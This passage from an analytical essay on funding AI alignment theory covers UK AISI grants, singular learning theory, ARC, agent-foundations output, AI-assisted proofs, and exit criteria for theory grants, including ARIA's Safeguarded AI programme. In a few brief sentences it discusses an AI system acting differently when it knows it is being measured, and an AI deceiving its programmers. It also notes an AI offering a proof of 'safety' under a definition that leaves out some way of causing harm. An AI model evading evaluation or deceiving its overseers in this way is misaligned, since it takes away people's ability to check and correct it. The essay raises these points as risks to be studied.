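The programme's future is also less certain than its size suggests. In February the government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to make other academic grants. A researcher who left a secure job hoping for a second-round grant would have been disappointed, as MIRI's mathematicians were when their sponsor changed its plans.

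### Theory about trained networks

Several of the theories that donors now fund are about existing neural networks. One Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are studying an alternative to the usual methods of adjusting a network during training. Today's methods produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. In theory, the new method's results should follow a known probability distribution. The researchers will test the method at a meaningful scale and see whether they can use this predictability to steer a network towards better-behaved solutions. If the results don't follow the distribution, either the theory or the way they applied it is wrong.

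Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. Take all the settings whose error is within ε of the best one nearby, and let V(ε) be the volume they occupy. For small ε, leaving out a slowly changing factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

λ is called the local learning coefficient. Making ε ten times smaller makes the volume ten times smaller if λ is 1, and a hundred times smaller if λ is 2. A larger λ means that the solution needs more precise settings and is, in this sense, more complex. Researchers can estimate λ while a network trains. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether such measurements can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty, which researchers can check by continuing the training.

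The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, uses theory for a different purpose. It wants mathematical explanations of a network's behaviour that are good enough to estimate how often the network will do something very rare. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion prompts, a company that tests it on a million prompts has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the failure, but will see it soon once millions of people use the model. A theorist could first check the method on behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand prompts, which is common enough for ordinary testing to confirm the estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not list ARC among its 2025 recommendations, and it is unclear who pays for ARC's work now.

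These funders still draw on the older mathematics. UK AISI's list of open questions cites Kosoy's work, but the institute asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the largest computers available, rather than proofs about idealised reasoners that nobody could run, such as Solomonoff's. It wants a way to represent hypotheses that favours simple ones and still lets an agent find the best plan in polynomial time. A solution would remove one of the main obstacles to using theories like logical induction, but it would not show that language models reason as these theories describe.

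MIRI's old doubt about tests on weaker systems applies to all this research, because a measurement that works on a small network may fail on an AI system that knows people are measuring it.

### How much of the field is theory

Nobody seems to have published a count of money or staff for each kind of alignment theory. The closest source on money is *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which is based on a brief look at the websites of 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended. It reports that 86 per cent of the money went to AI, but this includes policy groups and journalism as well as research.

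For research output, Shallow Review's *Theory* sorts recent papers by agenda:

| Agenda | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Natural abstractions (how different minds come to share concepts) | 10 |
| Formal predictions of AI behaviour, such as power-seeking | 10 |
| Corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction) | 9 |
| High-actuation spaces (AI on unfamiliar kinds of hardware) | 7 |
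| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's approach) | 5 |
| Tiling agents | 4 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 |

Agent foundations, tiling and the learning-theoretic agenda together account for 20 of the 65 entries, so research in MIRI's tradition has continued. But the reviewers chose which papers to list, and they may have listed at most ten for the busiest subjects. The table also doesn't show how many people do the work or whether anyone pays them. Some may be living on savings or have other jobs.

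### If AI systems can write the proofs

AI has given theorists a new argument for funding, which the organisers of the 2026 seminar make in their retrospective, *AFFINE*. They think AI models are improving fastest at precisely stated problems with easily checked answers, including technical mathematics. Demski told them that with Claude 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new way. The organisers expect people to hand over much of alignment research to such systems. They think progress will then depend on people who understand the problem well enough to find the right questions, and that funders should therefore train those people now.

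The organisers run a seminar that teaches this skill, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also admit they can't measure whether they succeeded. They asked participants to look in the right direction without producing anything, and they cite how often people filled and refilled the whiteboards. On average, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on how they understood the alignment problem at 8.6. These ratings show that people valued the month, but not that anyone left with better questions.

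How much cheap proofs help depends on how theorists spend their time. Let q be the share of a project that goes on finding and stating the question, and suppose that AI makes the rest k times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (q + (1 − q)/k)

If proofs become 100 times faster, a researcher who spends a fifth of a project formulating the question and the rest proving results finishes almost five times as quickly. If formulating the question takes nine-tenths of the project, the researcher works only 11 per cent faster. Agent foundations is probably closer to the second case, because its researchers describe most of their work as getting less confused.

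This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Proofs can also help people choose a question, because researchers often learn that a definition is bad by proving that nothing can satisfy it. Löb's theorem ruled out the simplest definition of a program that trusts its successor in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues began with 17 desirable properties of a reasoner, some of which contradict each other. Those properties form 136 pairs, and a mathematician might take weeks over a single difficult pair. An AI system that could settle each pair in an hour would quickly show which combinations were worth pursuing, so q would fall as well.

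AI that makes theorems easier to prove is much less useful for finding out whether a theorem matters to a real machine. In the donor's formula, it raises S, the chance that researchers finish the theory in time, but has little direct effect on N, the chance that safe AI needs the theory, or U, the chance that builders use it. If it raised S from 5 to 20 per cent, the illustrative starting estimate would rise from 0.45 to 1.8 per cent. That is a substantial improvement for a donor who already believes in the theory, but it gives no new reason to donate to someone who thinks N is close to zero.

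Soares and Fallenstein warned against handing alignment problems to a system that might deceive its programmers. Deception is less of a worry with formal proofs, since a simple program can check every step without trusting whoever wrote them. But people still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. An AI system could give a valid proof that a design is "safe" under a definition that leaves out some way of causing harm. This could happen without deception, since, as UK AISI points out, an honest AI researcher can also be wrong.

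If AFFINE's organisers are right, UK AISI may be paying people for work that AI will soon do best. In 2025 UK AISI thought that ten times as many theorists could usefully work on problems that it and others had already stated. AI systems may solve many of these problems before the new theorists finish their training. The scarce skill would then be turning a gap in a safety argument into a mathematical question, as UK AISI's own team does. But that team starts from a method of training AI that people might use, which gives it some basis for deciding which questions matter. AFFINE doesn't want its participants to be constrained by such a starting point, because it thinks the available methods and concepts miss the hardest part of the alignment problem.

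Donors to the second kind of work would be in much the same position as MIRI's donors in 2015, except that one of the old signs of progress is now weaker. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked reviewers how long a graduate student would need to reproduce a result. If an AI system can prove a similar theorem in an afternoon, a difficult proof is no longer much evidence that the researcher is exceptional, and a long list of papers may show only that someone had access to a good model.

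## Milestones and exit criteria for theory grants

A milestone is a result that a funder and researchers agree in advance to treat as a sign of progress. An exit criterion is a condition, also agreed in advance, under which funding stops. MIRI's donors set few of either for the mathematics. Open Philanthropy's 2016 conditions for renewal did not include proving a specific theorem, and the anonymous gift that MIRI announced in 2021 had a yearly limit that controlled only how fast MIRI could spend the money.

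Funders who can't test a theory by experiment can still set conditions, but researchers can satisfy most of them without making real progress.

### Conditions a funder could set

A donor could name an open problem and a deadline. In 2014, for example, a donor could have given MIRI three years to find a way of assigning probabilities to unproved statements, along with a list of properties the method should have. MIRI would probably have met this milestone with logical induction, which has 12 of the 17 properties that its creators collected. The donor would have identified MIRI's best work this way, but still wouldn't have known whether it would make AI safer.

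Researchers can also meet this kind of milestone with little effort, by proposing a problem they have almost solved or adding assumptions until it becomes easy. The milestone's wording matters a lot. For example, a donor who had asked for "a program that can trust its successor" would have had to decide whether to accept Fallenstein and Kumar's solution, which requires the programmers to choose the number of successors in advance.

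Researchers can also write down what they expect to achieve and how likely it is. Soares did this for MIRI's public research, but he scored the results himself. An outside judge could have scored them instead, using a standard penalty of

(p − x)²

where p is the probability the researcher gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. But a researcher who gives a 5 per cent chance of a major result every year, and never gets one, pays a penalty of only 0.0025 each time, which is an excellent score. Forecasts show whether researchers know how well they are doing, and a team can know perfectly well that it is getting nowhere. This would still have been useful in 2019. If Soares had attached a date and a probability to the exciting results he expected, donors would have had something to check a year later.

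If nobody solves the problem, a prize costs the funder nothing and the researchers bear the whole loss. A team that spends $5 million on a problem with a 10 per cent chance of success would need a prize of $50 million to break even on average. Smaller prizes mostly suit people who already have a salary. MIRI hoped to fund prizes, but it would have had to state its questions precisely enough for a judge to recognise an answer, and much of its research consisted of working out what the precise questions were. Someone could also win by satisfying the wording of a question in a way its author never intended.

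Renewal could depend on whether anyone outside the team uses the work. MIRI might have had to persuade a machine-learning group to build a fast approximation to logical induction and report whether it gave better probabilities than ordinary methods. This would be harder to fake than a list of publications, but friends can adopt a theory as a favour, and a team with enough money can pay people to use its work.

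In an adversarial review, the funder hires a capable critic to attack the work. The critic might look for a gap in a proof, a simpler method that works as well, or a realistic AI system to which the theorem does not apply. For the engineering-heavy programme, MIRI would have had to let the critic read private research. Researchers can pass by suggesting a friendly critic, or by claiming so little that there is nothing to attack. The funder should choose the critic and decide beforehand what finding would count against the work.

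A fixed end date requires the least judgement. If donors had agreed in 2013 to pay for exactly five years, MIRI would have had to make a new case in 2018. Researchers can't move the date, but as it approaches they can say, perhaps sincerely, that a breakthrough is close. Donors may be unable to check such a claim. They could not have checked Soares's unpublished solution to the tiling problem, for example.

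Funders can combine most of these conditions with staged payments, paying for one stage and deciding after a review whether to fund the next. MIRI would have needed something to show at each review. Researchers can prepare for reviews by holding back a finished result until they need it.

### How much a review has to reveal

Suppose a five-year theory programme costs $1 million a year and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Without a review, each million dollars buys a 2 per cent chance of success (0.10/5).

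Now suppose that the funder reviews the programme after the second year and stops paying if it fails. Call the programme good if it would succeed given all five years, and bad if it would not. The review passes 80 per cent of good programmes and 30 per cent of bad ones. The chance of passing is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%

The funder always pays for two years and has a 35 per cent chance of paying for three more, so the expected cost is 2 + 0.35 × 3, or $3.05 million. The chance of success falls to 8 per cent because the review stops some good programmes. But the chance of success per million dollars is 0.08/3.05, or about 2.6 per cent, which is 31 per cent higher than without the review.

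The result depends heavily on the quality of the review:

| Programmes that pass | Chance of success | Expected cost | Success per $1 million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no review) | 10% | $5 million | 2.0% | – |
| 80% of good, 30% of bad | 8% | $3.05 million | 2.6% | +31% |
| 80% of good, 65% of bad | 8% | $4.0 million | 2.0% | about 0 |
| 50% of good, 50% of bad | 5% | $3.5 million | 1.4% | −29% |
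| 15% of good, 5% of bad | 1.5% | $2.18 million | 0.7% | −66% |

A review that passes half of each kind is no better than a coin toss, and the funder would do better without it. An exit rule helps only if the review is informative, and the third row shows that a slightly informative review may not be enough.

The last row uses the earlier illustration of MIRI's warning about expert reviews, in which a reviewer responds warmly to 15 per cent of good work and 5 per cent of bad work. The review is informative, because a good programme is three times as likely to pass as a bad one. But a funder who stopped after every cool response would abandon 85 per cent of good programmes after paying for two years of each.

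This funder should not automatically stop after a cool response. The programme still has a 9 per cent chance of success, and finishing it costs another $3 million. That is 3 per cent per million dollars, which is better than the original 2 per cent because the first two years are already paid for. In the second row, a programme that fails the review has only a 3 per cent chance of success, so the remaining $3 million would buy about 1 per cent per million dollars. The funder should stop in that case if it can get 2 per cent per million elsewhere.

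Stopping early also makes sense only if the donor has a better use for the money. The review in the second row saves $1.95 million on average but reduces this programme's chance of success by two percentage points. A donor who agreed with Larks that MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" if its view was correct might not have accepted that trade-off.

### Whether reviews steer theorists towards easy problems

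The calculation assumes that researchers do the same work whether or not they face a review. But theorists who need to pass a review may choose problems they can solve before it.

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies this choice with a two-period economic model. In each period, a worker can shirk, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance of success is unknown.

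To see how this works, suppose that a researcher makes one attempt a year for two years and wants as many successes as possible. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be good, in which case it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, or useless. Its chance of success in the first year is therefore 40 per cent. If it works, the researcher knows it is good and uses it again. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the familiar method. The expected numbers of successes are

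new method first: 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02

familiar method twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00

The new method is slightly better, even though it will probably fail in the first year. Now suppose that the funder ends the project after a first-year failure:

new method first: 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72

familiar method first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The familiar method is now the better choice. The researcher works as hard as before but more cautiously, and the funder may never find out what the new method could do.

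Manso found that someone who wants exploration should tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and pay well for later success. Under the best contract in his model, a person who fails first and succeeds later earns more than one who does the reverse. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but makes the familiar method more attractive, so it can help or hurt. If Habryka was right about the integrity of MIRI's staff, shirking was a minor worry, and donors had little to gain from such threats.

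Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants explored more when the researchers paid them in a way that tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success.

Tolerating failure may not be enough if people still fear the consequences. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank gave it a target failure rate of 30 per cent, but only 10 per cent of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often. Senior managers considered raising the target to 40 per cent.

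Manso's advice only partly applies to agent foundations, however. Failure is worth tolerating partly because people learn from it. In Manso's model, everyone eventually sees whether the first attempt worked, and he proves that a funder who can see this first must tell the researcher, who otherwise cannot know whether to continue with the new method or go back to the old one. MIRI's donors could tolerate failure, but neither they nor the researchers could observe whether the theory was making future AI safer.

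Some evidence also comes from working scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American research charity that tolerates early failure, with researchers on NIH grants, whose reviews were less forgiving. According to the blog Nintil, the study covered 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted the NIH group to resemble the HHMI group more closely.

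HHMI support increased a scientist's publications by an estimated 39 per cent, and publications among the most-cited 1 per cent by an estimated 96 per cent. The HHMI investigators also had more failures. They published 35 per cent more articles that received fewer citations than their least-cited work from before their appointment. Their research used newer keywords than the comparison group's, and a wider range of journals cited it. These results suggest that the investigators took more risks, because higher productivity alone would not be expected to lead to more of these failures.

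The 96 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks. HHMI looked for investigators who had already had a major success. Before their appointments, they had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 per cent as the comparison group. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, an increase of only 16 per cent. The 16 per cent probably understates HHMI's effect, since career totals include earlier papers, but it shows how much the larger figure depends on the statistical adjustments. Nintil also disputes the claim that a typical NIH grant of this kind lasts only three years, and reports that fewer than a tenth are that short. The bigger difference may be in renewal, which HHMI grants more than 80 per cent of the time.

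Even if the estimate is right, it may not apply to MIRI, because HHMI funds unusually successful biologists who can run experiments, and MIRI's mathematicians could not run comparable ones.

If a funder had ended MIRI's research after the unenthusiastic reviews of the two papers that led to logical induction, the work would have stopped just before its best result.

Other economists disagree with HHMI's supporters. Nintil cites a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. Nintil replies that researchers choose what to propose partly by guessing what will get funded, so if they expect funders to stop slow projects, they may never propose the slow ones that could have produced breakthroughs.

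A funder can reduce this problem without giving up reviews by using the first to check whether the researchers attacked a hard problem and can explain what went wrong, and a later one to check for results. HHMI did something similar. Its investigators thought the first review was lax and based more on whether they had started uncertain new projects than on what they had achieved, while the second depended much more on performance. A theory funder can also count an impossibility proof as a success, so that researchers don't avoid problems that may have no solution.

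Money for winding down a project also helps, because researchers can take more risks when they know they will have time to find other work. HHMI provides two further years of support when it does not renew an appointment. Demski, by contrast, lost research time to applying for grants and jobs.

But an AI safety donor may not have time to be so patient. HHMI appointments last seven years. On similar terms, a team that started in 2013 would have had its lenient review in 2020 and its strict one in 2027. In MIRI's 2023 poll, the median researcher expected AGI in about 2032. Milestones may push theorists towards easier problems, but a donor who waited until 2027 for a strict review would have little time left to fund anything else.

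### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put some of these methods into practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the first plan for a £59 million programme. ARIA wanted AI to help manage systems such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. It hoped successful examples would build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks such guarantees.

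This mathematics has a much more direct use than agent foundations. One kind of guarantee relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches the state people want. Suppose x is the error in a grid's frequency and a controller halves it every second. Then V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value every second, which shows that the error shrinks towards zero. For a complicated controller, a suitable function may be very hard to find but much easier to check. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann proposes that AI systems search for the function and a small, trusted program check it.

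The proof applies to a real grid only to the extent that the model of the grid is accurate. Engineers can check the model against a working grid, but MIRI had no superintelligent machine to check its idealised agents against.

ARIA planned to commit the money in steps. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the first call for theory offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, with 10 to 16 awards expected. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* proposed a single £18 million grant for machine learning, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would have worked from early 2026 until the end of 2027. Applicants had to propose technical milestones, which ARIA would settle with the winner. For practical applications, ARIA planned to pay groups to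 study what users needed, and expected to give two to four of them much larger grants.

ARIA never awarded the £18 million grant. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues he would probably not select any applicant, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for.

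ARIA then cancelled the larger grants for applications such as power grids, although it let existing projects finish and considered extending a few. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explained that events had disproved one of the agency's hypotheses, which was that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper is less useful if people can get such AI another way. Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, also thought that governments were now less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time.

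The theorists, however, kept their contracts. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematics and the software built on it, and redirected its applications towards cybersecurity. An earlier American programme gave ARIA some reason for optimism. Ammann reports that its formally verified software, including software on a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers.

A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call for proposals that opened in September 2026. Teams will work in eight-week cycles to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will try to break it. This is a much faster test than anything MIRI's donors had. A successful attack on a system with a valid proof would show that the proof relied on a wrong assumption or covered the wrong property. ARIA can choose to make no awards in a round or close the call early.

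By dividing the programme into stages, ARIA avoided spending £18 million on work that it thought AI companies would soon do anyway, but up to five teams had worked on proposals for a grant that nobody received. ARIA changed course because AI developed faster than it expected, not because any team missed a milestone, so the case doesn't show that milestones can identify weak theory. Ammann's plan lists things the theorists should deliver, such as precise definitions of languages for modelling complex systems, but it doesn't set a minimum result they must achieve to keep their funding. ARIA also intends to keep revising what counts as an ambitious goal for the applications. This is sensible while AI is changing so quickly, but it will make it harder to tell whether the programme has failed.

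ARIA's failed hypothesis suggests another kind of exit criterion, a prediction about the world on which the case for the research depends. Open Philanthropy could have turned its advisers' 2016 warning about deep learning into such a criterion. It could have listed abilities that would make transformative AI more likely to arrive soon, such as writing working software from a description in ordinary English, and agreed to reconsider its support if deep learning achieved them by a certain date. MIRI's mathematicians could not have affected the result by choosing easier problems. They could still have disputed what followed from it, since a donor who thinks deep learning makes AI harder to understand might want to fund more theory.
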